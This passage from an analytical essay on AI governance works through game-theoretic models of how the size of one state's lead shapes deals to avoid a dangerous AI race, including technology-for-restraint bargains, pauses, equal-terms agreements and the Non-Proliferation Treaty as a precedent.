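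Gan's common rule is closer to a speed limit than to a joint project, since each lab keeps its own systems. The paper also considers a case more like a joint project, in which all the labs publish their capability findings immediately and so work from one shared frontier. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears the whole danger of its own research, so they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. If they also did private research outside the shared frontier, they would have a reason to speed up again.

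High danger could also slow a race without any agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced firms race flat out for ever if the danger is low enough. If it is high enough, this is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while. At levels of danger in between, either pattern can hold. If two equally advanced states would restrain themselves anyway, the joint project has less to add, because their alternative to it is better than a race.

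In Gan's model, all labs have the same technology and computing power, so none leads or lags. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' findings are about the number of firms and the resources each has. Merging two equals removes a whole competitor, but merging a leader with a state that was about to drop out removes very little competition. We can't tell from a result about the number of competitors where an eight-month lead falls between these two cases.

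### A laggard with little to lose

The laggard might not drop out or become more careful as it falls behind. Gan's model of how labs compete for the prize helps show what it might do, although the paper applies the model only to equal labs. Under this model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. With two competitors, an eight-month lead gives the leader a 65% chance of the prize, and a two-year lead gives it 86%.

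The further behind a state is, the less it loses if everything is destroyed. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of winning and the laggard has a 5% chance. If the laggard saves one month by cutting precautions, its chance rises to about 5.4%, a relative gain of about 7%. If losing is worth nothing, the laggard should accept up to about a 7% chance of ruining everybody in return for that month. The leader's chance would rise only from 95% to 95.3%, so it should accept a risk of less than 0.4%.

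The laggard should accept much less risk if it keeps something after losing. In Gan's baseline, where each lab has a business worth a third of the prize whether or not it wins, the laggard should accept a risk of only about 1% for the month. A government that expects its country to be permanently dominated after losing the race has little reason to be careful, unlike one that expects its country to be safe and prosperous. The race is therefore more dangerous, and winning it more valuable, if the winner could dominate the loser, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt.

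A careless laggard can keep the zone open. Suppose the leader's own work has a 6% chance of ending in catastrophe, as in the last row of the worked example, and the laggard has a separate 15% chance of causing one. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race is then 0.94 × 0.85, or about 0.80, so the race risk is back at 0.20. The zone runs from 82% to 94% for the leader and is 11.6 points wide again. A 3.2% chance from the laggard would be enough to stop the zone from closing.

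Whether the gain from pooling shrinks as the lead grows depends on whether a state that is well behind can cause a catastrophe for everybody. In Gan's model it can, because an accident at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger comes only from the most capable system, so a racing follower adds none until it catches up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, only the winning team's precautions matter. A weaker system is probably dangerous only if the threat comes from its absolute abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, or from the laggard's lack of safety methods. If danger begins above a fixed level of capability, a state that is behind will eventually reach that level unless the leader has won and can stop it from doing so.

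A careless laggard also has a stronger bargaining position. When the leader has a 95% chance of winning, its smallest acceptable share is 96% if the laggard is harmless and 82% if the laggard raises the race risk to 0.20. Knowing this, a laggard might neglect safety on purpose, or at least not hurry to improve it. The leader might prefer to pay the laggard to stop, which could reveal fewer of its secrets than a joint programme would.

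### Do unequal companies pool their research?

Companies have often faced a similar choice, usually without any risk of catastrophe. In *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS*, Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007) found that a difference in size discourages firms from forming research joint ventures together, and that sharing costs is an important reason to form one. Their 2000 working paper, *Strategic Choice of Partners*, gives the reasoning in detail.

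In one model, two firms sell the same product, but one has lower production costs. If they do cost-cutting research separately, the low-cost firm invests more because it sells more units, and the cost gap grows. If they form a venture, both get the same cost reduction and the gap stays the same. The venture therefore helps the high-cost firm and hurts the low-cost firm in the market. The high-cost firm can offer to pay most of the research bill, but this only works if the venture raises their combined profits.

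Suppose the price is $10 minus the number of units the two firms sell together, and the firms start with costs of $5 and $6 a unit. Working separately, they cut their costs to $3 and $5 and earn $9 and $1 before paying for research. In a venture, each cuts its costs by $1.50, and they earn $6.25 and $2.25. The large firm loses $2.75 and the small one gains only $1.25, so the firms can't divide the research bill in a way that satisfies both unless the venture saves at least $1.50 on research. These numbers are invented, but they follow the logic of the model. Röller and colleagues show that when the initial gap is large enough, the firms don't form a venture, however they divide the costs.

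In the worked example, the shares always add up to the whole prize, but in the model they may not. If a decisive system is worth 1 to a sole owner but only 0.9 in total to two competing owners, then v is −0.10. The gain from pooling falls from 0.11 to 0.015, even with the race risk at 0.20.

Röller and colleagues tested the idea using public filings under a 1984 American law that limited firms' antitrust damages if they registered their research ventures. They studied 174 ventures registered between 1988 and 1994, with 445 participating firms, and matched the firms into 20,942 pairs. In 502 of those pairs, or 2.4%, the two firms were in a venture together. The researchers estimated how the probability of a shared venture changed with the difference between the firms' assets, controlling for their industries, their other ventures, the number of members and the expected effect on research spending.

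Firms that differed more in size were less likely to form a shared venture. The estimate was −0.114 with a standard error of 0.033, so it is unlikely to be chance. A rise of 0.1 in the index of size difference lowers the probability of a shared venture by about one percentage point, which is a lot when the average is 2.4%. But the index is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the difference in assets divided by the larger firm's assets, and divided again by the logarithm of the number of members. That definition caps it at 1.44, yet the paper reports an average of 1.24 and a maximum of 1.67, so the direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size. The sample also leans towards large firms, because small ones had less reason to register and often didn't report their research spending.

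Complementary inputs may have helped some ventures. For example, ceramics and aerospace companies worked together on composite materials, and pairs of firms from their broader industries were among the most likely to share a venture, though that estimate is less certain. Röller and colleagues also acknowledge that their model's result might reverse if the stronger firm gained more from the venture than the weaker one. In AI, the leader would gain more if the laggard had something it badly needed, such as electricity.

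A leading state, like the large firm, would be helping a rival to keep up. It may care about this more than a company does, since a company loses only profits when a competitor grows stronger. Companies can also enforce their agreements in court, and the firms in the sample took part in an average of about three ventures each, so no single venture decided their future. States would have neither advantage. However, the firms had no catastrophe to avoid, and avoiding one is the largest part of the gain in the AI example when the two states are level. Company experience is probably a better guide to a race in which the leader is already careful and the laggard harmless, because a joint project then offers little beyond combined inputs and saved work.

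## Technology in return for restraint: a model in which the gap must be neither too small nor too large

A leader with little to gain from a joint project may still want the laggard out of the race, and it could offer technology instead of a share of the prize. Stafford and Trager model when such a bargain would hold and find that it can fail because the lead is either too short or too long.

The paper is still a draft, labelled "preliminary". *International institutions and agreements*, a list of publications from the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates it July 2022 and names no journal. Stafford and Trager prove one of their two main results, while the other rests partly on numerical computation.

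### The rules of the race

Time runs in periods of unspecified length, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. Each period goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. Research may produce a discovery, an accident, both or neither. An accident hurts both states equally, whoever caused it.
3. If a discovery takes a state past the unknown threshold for transformative AI, the decisive system in this model, the race ends.
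4. If the race goes on, the state with more knowledge can share as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

Each discovery also yields a benefit in every later period. The leader gets all of that benefit while it alone has the discovery, but the two states split it once both have it, so by sharing, the leader permanently gives up half. The laggard runs no risk of an accident with shared technology, because the leader has already tested it.

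Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. The leader doesn't have to share anything when it reaches transformative AI. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. No court enforces the bargain, so it holds only if both states prefer it to racing at every step.

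Under the bargain, the laggard gains knowledge almost as fast as it would in a race, without paying for research. Both states also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

### When a long enough lead prevents a race

The Hopeless Laggard effect, in which a state far enough behind stops racing, depends on α, the value per period of each ordinary AI discovery to a state that will never win. In Stafford and Trager's main computed case, a period of research costs 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each state's research also causes accidents that cost both states 0.25 a period on average. A benefit next period is worth 95% of the same benefit now, so an income of 1 a period for ever, starting next period, is worth 19 today.

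A laggard with no chance of winning loses 1.25 a period by racing, through its research and its own accidents. It also has a 40% chance of a discovery worth α/2 a period, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 19 × α/2 = 3.8α. If α is below about 0.33, the gain is smaller than the loss, so the laggard drops out once it is far enough behind, and the leader doesn't have to share anything.

If α is higher, even a hopeless laggard keeps researching, but the leader may share technology to prevent the laggard's accidents. Withholding a discovery gains the leader α/2 a period. It doesn't otherwise slow the laggard, because a racing laggard makes discoveries about as fast as the leader would have shared them. In the race that follows, the laggard's accidents reduce the leader's payoff by 0.25 a period. When all the payoffs are added up, the leader keeps sharing with a hopeless laggard if α/2 is at most 0.25,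 which means α is at most 0.5.

With these numbers, a long enough lead prevents a race only if α is 0.5 or less. Above that, two states that are far apart both keep researching until one of them reaches transformative AI. Stafford and Trager prove that such a threshold always exists. It rises with the harm accidents cause, because greater harm makes research less attractive to the laggard and makes the laggard's research worse for the leader.

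McGuire argues that a longer American lead would lead Beijing to negotiate. The argument is strongest if AI short of the decisive system is worth little to China. But ordinary AI is already useful in industry, science and war, and a government that expected to lose the race might still want its own.

### When only a middle gap works

When α is too high for the Hopeless Laggard effect, a race may still be avoidable if the gap is in a middle range. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

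- discoveries come often enough;
- ordinary knowledge is valuable, but not so valuable that both states would always rather race;
- each discovery has a low enough chance of being the one that leads to transformative AI;
- the difference between winning and losing is large enough.

In the model's example, α is 0.9 and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The winner then gets 1 a period forever and the loser loses 4 a period. The other numbers are as before. The laggard refuses the bargain if the gap is one discovery, both states accept if it is two, and the leader refuses if it is three or more.

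The table shows how strongly each state prefers the bargain to a race, measured in units of one period's research cost. A minus sign means that the state would rather race. The figures follow from the model's rules and match the pattern of acceptances and refusals that Stafford and Trager report. The leader's figures apply when it has a new discovery and must decide whether to share an old one.

| Gap in discoveries | Leader's odds of winning a race | Leader's gain from the bargain, if losing costs 4 | Laggard's gain, if losing costs 4 | Leader's gain, if losing costs 1 | Laggard's gain, if losing costs 1 |
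|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | +3.1 | −4.1 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 76% | +0.8 | +2.2 | −1.6 | +5.9 |
| 3 | 83% | −0.5 | +5.8 | −1.8 | +7.8 |

As the gap grows, the laggard has less chance of winning and the bargain looks better to it, while the leader has less to fear from a race and values the bargain less. If the penalty for losing is 4, both are willing only at a gap of two, and the leader only barely. The 80% odds in the worked example would fall between a gap of two, where the bargain holds, and a gap of three, where it doesn't. With other numbers the bargain holds over a wider range of gaps, and in some cases a gap of one is enough.

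These gaps are hard to convert into months. With these numbers, a state makes a discovery every two and a half periods on average, and transformative AI is about 25 periods away. If a period is a month, a gap of two discoveries is five months of work and transformative AI is two years away. If a period is a quarter, the gap is fifteen months and transformative AI is more than six years away. The model therefore can't show whether an eight-month lead is inside the window.

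### Why higher stakes can open the window

When the penalty for losing is only 1 a period, the laggard accepts the bargain at every gap, since it has little reason to race. The leader refuses at every gap, because it shares technology only when it is afraid of losing. Lower stakes therefore don't make agreement easier.

At a gap of one, for example, withholding a discovery is worth about 8.6 to the leader. The race that follows reduces this by about 4.8 through accidents and lost knowledge benefits, whatever the stakes. If the harm from losing the race is 1, the chance that the laggard will win takes off another 2.6. The total reduction of 7.4 is less than 8.6, so the leader prefers to withhold. If the harm is 4, that chance takes off 6.9 instead, and the total of 11.7 is enough to make the leader share.

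But higher stakes also make the laggard more reluctant to give up. If the penalty for losing is 8 and everything else stays the same, the laggard refuses at gaps of one and two, the leader refuses at four, and the bargain works only at three. So raising the stakes from 1 to 4 makes a bargain possible, but raising them further means it requires a longer lead. A government that believes the loser will be permanently dominated may need to be further behind before it will stop.

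### Why paying the laggard can fail

Instead of sharing its technology, the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager find that payment sometimes works when sharing doesn't. Payment also lets the gap grow, because the laggard does no research. If something unexpected, such as a change of government, later tempts the laggard to race again, it will be further behind and less likely to try.

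The growing gap can also ruin the deal. Suppose the laggard would give up the race without payment once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. At a gap of nine, the laggard knows the payments are about to stop, so it does better to race while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at nine, which gives the laggard a reason to race at eight, and so on back to the start. A lump sum doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and keep researching.

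Payment is most likely to break down when discoveries come quickly, because the laggard can be fairly sure the payments will end soon. If discoveries are rare, payments can go on for a long time even when the gap is one step from the end, and the laggard may be content to take them. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the gap stays the same. The laggard can always return to the race from where it left off, and that threat keeps the leader sharing. But sharing also requires the leader to keep its rival strong, which may be hard to defend at home.

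Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also let the laggard use its AI remotely without explaining how it works. This would probably work like a payment, because the laggard would get the benefits without learning how to build such systems. The leader could therefore cut off access later with less to fear.

### Hidden research and hidden discoveries

In the basic model, each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider two versions in which one side cannot see what the other is doing.

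In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't openly use what it finds beyond the level the leader has shared, and an accident would reveal the research. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and a leader that expects this never agrees to share. For others, the laggard does better by keeping its promise even though nobody can check, because transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely or very damaging. Stafford and Trager add that, for some values, the laggard would keep its promise even with no risk of being caught, because it would rather receive technology than pay to develop it.

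In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't insist on one old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. The deal can now collapse through bad luck. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead, hands one over every three periods, and has a 40% chance of making a new one each period. There is about a 5% chance that it finds nothing for six periods in a row. By then it has given away its whole lead, and it may have nothing to hand over when the next transfer is due. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so both go back to racing. The bargain can still hold if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their value is in a middle range, and transformative AI is unlikely to come with any one of them.

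Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would be visible, because a state would have to hire people and acquire equipment. They think a little cheating might even help by making laggards more willing to sign.

Cheating is likely to be harder to detect for AI than for nuclear weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but that AI capabilities have no equivalent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites work by Vaynman and Volpe on why some technologies are harder than others to control by treaty. If the military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, what they see is more likely to include secrets. AI seems to have both problems, so a state might refuse inspection even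 if it did not intend to cheat.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to illustrate how the bargain can work. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The objectors included several that a 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged able to build a bomb within ten years.

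From the second half of 1967, the two superpowers revised their draft, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. In Article IV, all parties undertake to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. In their account, the superpowers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they were not too close and wanted help with nuclear energy.

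They also discuss an objection by Dane Swango, who argues that the treaty was not a trade of this kind. In his account, the United States had made no commitment to help states that gave up nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Eliza Gheorghe finds his case compelling in her review of his article (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8*). Article IV placed little burden on the United States, because it went on giving aid according to its wider interests, as before. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* adds that several governments tried to write in specific duties to share technology, but the other negotiators rejected these proposals.

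This is a serious objection to using the treaty as an example of the model. In the model, the laggard keeps its promise because breaking it would mean losing the technology. A state that could get reactors without signing had much less to lose. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of nuclear help was essential to persuading other states to accept the treaty, whatever Washington intended. They may be right, but the model also requires that the supply stop when a state cheats, and a promise can win signatures without that.

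The model fits the treaty better after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, finds that most major suppliers then made civilian nuclear help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and that the offer persuaded states to join. But Stafford and Trager also cite studies in which states that received such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them, though one of these studies found that joining the treaty reduced the chance of starting a weapons programme. The effect of the help is hard to separate from the motives of the states that asked for it, since a government that wants a bomb has extra reason to ask for a reactor.

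Civilian technology was also only one reason for restraint. Stafford and Trager mention security guarantees, and Francis Gavin, who introduces the forum, adds the threat of sanctions. Gavin argues that the superpowers cooperated because both wanted to keep the bomb from other states, whether friends or enemies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar view from Boudreaux and colleagues, that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread.

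This limits what we can learn from the treaty about the United States and China. The two main Cold War rivals were both on the leader's side of the bargain, and neither gave the other technology in return for stopping. Many of the states that gave up the bomb were allies under a superpower's protection. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that such states, in giving up a technology, take risks that a major power would not. The treaty is probably a better guide to what two AI powers could offer other states than to what they could offer each other.

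### What the model leaves out

The model has only two players. If the leader shares technology with one laggard, a third state may still be racing, and the leader would then get less in return. Stafford and Trager list a version with more players among the extensions still to be made.

The bargain also keeps the gap constant by design. Outside it, the laggard is as likely as the leader to make a discovery, and it learns nothing from the leader unless the leader shares. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, the follower improves through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader, until it catches up. If discoveries leak anyway, the laggard has less reason to give up research in exchange for them. The leader also can't hold the gap constant by sharing an old discovery each time it makes a new one, because the laggard will already have picked up some of the old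 ones.

In the model, the leader also gives up only half the value of the discovery by sharing. Hatz describes Ding's study of American decisions on whether to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. For complex technologies, sharing required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This joining cost would narrow the window of workable gaps by making the leader less willing to share.

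In this model, neither state chooses how careful to be, so the chance of an accident is the same whatever the gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), another preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let each state choose between a more powerful version of a technology that it understands less well and a weaker, safer one. They find that a laggard far behind gives up. If the two states are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners, because that is its only chance of winning. They compare it to a runner who is a little too far behind to win without cheating. If the laggard catches up completely, the risk of a shared disaster falls again.

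A reckless laggard gives the leader more reason to trade technology for restraint, and the laggard is likely to be most reckless at a middle gap. This might widen the Goldilocks window, the range of gaps at which a deal is possible. In the computed case, the leader refuses a deal at a gap of three by a margin of 0.5. If the expected harm from the laggard's accidents were 0.30 a period instead of 0.25, the leader would accept.

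In the model, accidents happen on the way to transformative AI, which itself carries no risk and gives the winner its prize. The bargain therefore does little to directly reduce the risk of losing control of transformative AI. It might help indirectly, since a leader with no rival behind it has less reason to rush, but the model doesn't include that effect.

The bargain also gives the laggard technology but no say in what the leader does with transformative AI. In the computed case, the leader hands over nine discoveries on average before it reaches transformative AI. Each is worth 0.45 a period to the laggard, about 4 in total, which roughly makes up for the 4 a period it loses if the leader wins the race. A partner in a joint project would have a vote. Even the nuclear arrangement gives the recipients some voice. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), 13 seats on the board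 of the International Atomic Energy Agency are guaranteed to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the member states elect the other 22.

A laggard that could lose everything might not consider the offered technology enough, however good it is. It would also have to trust the winner not to use its advantage, but the model fixes the cost of losing in advance.

The terms of the bargain are also fixed, at one old discovery for each new one. At a gap of three, the laggard would gain 5.8 from the bargain and the leader would lose only 0.5. The laggard could easily accept less technology, or offer something in return, and still benefit, but the basic model allows neither.

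## Deals with fixed terms: who walks away as the gap grows

In the worked example, the laggard can keep offering the leader a larger share as the leader gets stronger, at least while racing stays dangerous. Many agreements are less flexible. A treaty may give both members equal status, a pause may leave each state in its current position, and a government may refuse any stake it considers humiliating. When the terms can't change as the gap grows, one state eventually does better outside the deal, and the type of deal determines which one.

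### Equal terms

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie work out when a state would join an agreement that treats both sides alike. They set the value of the agreement to each state at 1. Winning the race outside the agreement is worth U(W). Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which has probability P(doom) if the states race. A state therefore stays out if

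U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win) > 1.

Their example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The first two terms then multiply to 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.35, so a state stays out if its chance of winning is above 1 / 1.35, or about 74%.

The 1.5 is a compromise. Winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as an equal agreement if states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, but about the same if they cared little about gaining more than they already hold. The 10% estimate starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie go higher because the respondents' figure allowed for some international coordination and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers.

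They also remark that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. With the values in their own example it wouldn't, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. It would join if P(doom) were above about 17%, or if concessions from the laggard raised the agreement's value to the leader by more than 8%. Both are plausible, so the remark may well be right.

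The laggard could easily give up the 8%. With a 20% chance of winning, it gets 0.27 from racing and 1 from the agreement. Even a leader that was certain to win would want only 1.35, and if the laggard loses exactly what the leader gains from each concession, the laggard would still have 0.65. The leader therefore leaves an equal agreement at a gap where both states would still do better under an unequal one than by racing.

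The 74% limit is very sensitive to U(W). In the worked example, where winning the whole prize is worth twice as much as winning half, the limit was 57%. Setting U(W) to 2 in Aarne and Petrie's formula gives nearly the same limit, 56%. At that value, P(doom) would have to rise to about a third to bring the limit back to 75%.

The model also makes the equal agreement look somewhat better than it is, because it gives a value of 0 both to being conquered by humans and to being destroyed by AI. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest. If losing were worth 0.3, the leader would have less to fear from a race, and the limit would fall from 74% to 68%. They also point out that a state with a very high chance of winning could give up part of its advantage to make a catastrophe less likely.

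Two states can have equal status in an agreement without being equally advanced. Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the initial members of the Executive Council that governs their pause, because any AI agreement depends on both taking part. As the gap grows, a laggard's power to wreck an agreement by staying out may shrink more slowly than its chance of winning. The formula reflects that power in P(doom), so equal status suits a strong leader only if a race with the laggard would be dangerous enough.

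A leader might prefer to offer its rivals a sovereignty guarantee instead of a joint project. Under a sovereignty guarantee, as Aarne and Petrie describe it, a state keeps its lead but promises that its AI won't threaten other states, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They count a joint project as a balance-of-power guarantee, the kind that stops any state from getting far ahead in AI, and they expect leading states to vastly prefer sovereignty guarantees. A laggard has good reason to be wary of a sovereignty guarantee, because by the time the leader could build weapons that nobody had foreseen, the laggard would be too far behind to bargain. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a lagging state may therefore press for a balance of power early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

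### A pause that keeps the ranking

A pause fixes which of two states is ahead, though it doesn't divide a prize between them. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing in this model means taking every precaution, so a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

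A safe win is worth 1 to a state. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C is how much worse a catastrophe is than getting nothing, in units of the prize. The worked example treats a catastrophe and getting nothing as equally bad, which amounts to setting C at 0.

The gap, Δ, is in the same units as the speed a state gains by racing, which is 0.15, so a laggard 0.15 behind could draw level by racing while the leader paused. The parameter σ reflects uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less the gap or racing affects who wins. The leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) when both states pause or both race.

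Roussel and colleagues calculate how large C must be for a state to pause, given that its rival is pausing too. They call this the cooperation threshold. For either state it is

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × q − 1,

where s is 0.85, the safety level of a racing state, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the two brackets multiply to about 5.2. At parity q is 50% for each state, so both need a catastrophe cost of about 1.6 prizes. At a gap of 0.1, the leader faces a rival with a 27% chance of winning and needs C to be only about 0.4. The laggard faces a rival with a 73% chance and needs about 2.8.

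The thresholds differ because the two states have different amounts to gain by breaking the pause. At a gap of 0.1, racing while the other state pauses raises the leader's chance of winning from 73% to 92% and the laggard's from 27% to 62%. Once the gap passes about 0.14, the leader would keep to a mutual pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing, while the laggard's threshold climbs towards 4.2.

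There is also a threshold for pausing when the rival races, and it is much higher, about 8.9 for both states at parity. Comparing all the thresholds gives four "worlds":

- Preemption: the only stable outcome is that both race.
- Trust: both racing and both pausing are stable, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
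- Safe Harmony: both pause, and nothing else is stable.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas put the worlds at these values of C:

| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With these values, Preemption covers the widest range of C at a gap of about 0.13, where both states race unless a catastrophe costs more than 3.1 times the prize. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race peaks when the states are neck and neck, but their formulas put the peak at this small gap. At wider gaps the leader becomes willing to pause alone, and the laggard takes advantage of it.

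The laggard has every reason to want a pause here, but it has trouble keeping one. If both states race, each has the same chance of winning as if both had paused, plus a 15% risk of catastrophe, so both do better with a mutual pause at every gap. The laggard would therefore sign, but if it could cheat without being caught at once, it would sign intending to break the pause. A leader that understands this may refuse to sign, only because it expects the laggard to cheat.

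A similar imbalance appears in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, two states that would split control equally after a contested race each get 2.5 from a mutual pause and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer. If the leader would instead have 80% of the control and nothing else changes, it gets 3.58 from the pause and has no reason to cheat. The laggard gets 1.42 from the pause but still gets 3.2 from an unanswered secret advance. It also gains less than the leader from replacing a race with a pause (1.14 against 1.86), so it would pay less for the monitoring that keeps both states honest.

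*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models only two equal countries and leaves unequal payoffs to future work. In its one-shot model, cooperation can be stable if the shared harm from a risky system is greater than the advantage of being first multiplied by the extra chance of being first that a country gains by accelerating. With the odds from Roussel and colleagues' model, that extra chance is 32 percentage points for each country at parity. At a gap of 0.1, it is 19 points for the leader and 35 for the laggard, so the laggard is again harder to keep in the deal.

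The laggard's threshold is lower if losing is less bad or the race is less predictable. At a gap of 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 2.8 to about 1.7, and raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it to about 1.2. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence of worry, but it doesn't show that a government values avoiding catastrophe at nearly three times the prize. The polls are also of Americans, but the laggard's threshold matters most.

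### A minimum stake

A laggard may demand a minimum share however far behind it falls. Suppose the laggard in the worked example insists on 20%. The demand makes no difference while the leader's odds are below about 79%, because the laggard needs more than 20% anyway. Above that, it narrows the zone of agreement. At 85% odds, the leader needs at least 73.7% and the laggard would have conceded up to 85.3%, but the minimum caps the leader's share at 80%, so the zone is 6.3 points wide instead of 11.6. At 92.5% odds, the leader needs 80% and the zone closes.

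| Smallest stake the laggard will accept | Leader's odds at which the zone closes |
|---|---|
| 10% | never |
| 20% | 92.5% |
| 30% | 80.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 56.9% |

A minimum share for the laggard of less than about 14% always leaves room for a deal, because the race in this example is dangerous enough that even a leader certain to win would accept 86%. If the race becomes less risky as the lead grows, at the illustrative rates used earlier, a 20% minimum rules out a deal once the leader's odds of winning reach about 83%.

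A laggard that turns down a 15% stake when its fallback is worth less hurts itself, but Herbst and colleagues' weaker players did much the same. A lagging government could also deliberately limit what it can accept. If its parliament will only ratify a stake of 20% or more, the leader has to offer 20% or proceed without the laggard, and for some range of leads this gets the laggard a better deal. This is risky because the laggard has to guess how far ahead the leader is. A veto or a rule of equal status can work the same way without a stated percentage.

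### Who refuses which deal

| Type of deal | Who refuses at a small gap | Who refuses at a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiable shares, if racing is equally dangerous at any gap | neither | neither |
| Equal terms, with U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1 | neither | the leader, above 74% odds |
| A pause that keeps the ranking, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 | both, if a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 prizes | the laggard, if it costs less than about 3 to 4 prizes |
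| A minimum stake of 20% for the laggard | neither | the leader, above 92.5% odds |
| Technology for restraint, at one old discovery for each new one | the laggard | the leader |

The leader tends to leave deals that take away its lead, and the laggard tends to leave or cheat on deals that preserve it. Stafford and Trager's trade of technology for restraint preserves the lead but requires the leader to share technology, so either side could leave. A leader who wants a pause and a laggard who wants an equal partnership could both sincerely want to cooperate and still propose deals the other can't accept.

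An experiment gives some support to the idea that large gaps deter the better-placed party. Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026), in *When Goliath Shares with David*, study competitors who can exchange information when one starts with more of it. In their model, the exchange begins only if the better-informed partner gives up a small enough advantage, and in the laboratory fewer pairs began to share as the initial difference grew. Once a pair had begun, the initial difference didn't predict whether one of them would later defect. In the pause, by contrast, a larger gap makes the laggard's promise harder to keep. Partners who are exchanging knowledge have a reason to continue that doesn't depend on where they started, whereas a paused laggard stays behind. Like the companies in research ventures, the participants had no catastrophe to avoid.

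### Which terms can be divided

Money, computing power and access to models are fairly easy to divide. Forethought's plan allocates votes by equity. The United States gets 52%, the other founding members share 15%, countries that stop training their own frontier models get 10%, and the project sells the remaining 23% in stages. The plan also puts half of the data centres in the United States. A different gap would require different percentages but no change to the design.

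Access to a model is nearly as flexible. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which a state privately runs another state's model on its own chips but can't copy the model or remove its safeguards. The leader could charge a market price but couldn't withdraw the model afterwards. A leader further ahead could charge more or share a slightly older model.

A pause has fewer terms to adjust, but the states can still negotiate the condition for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that with a larger gap the signatories might favour conditions that track the danger more accurately, even if those conditions have less precedent and are harder to check. A laggard would care a great deal about the choice, because ending the pause early would restart a race it is likely to lose.

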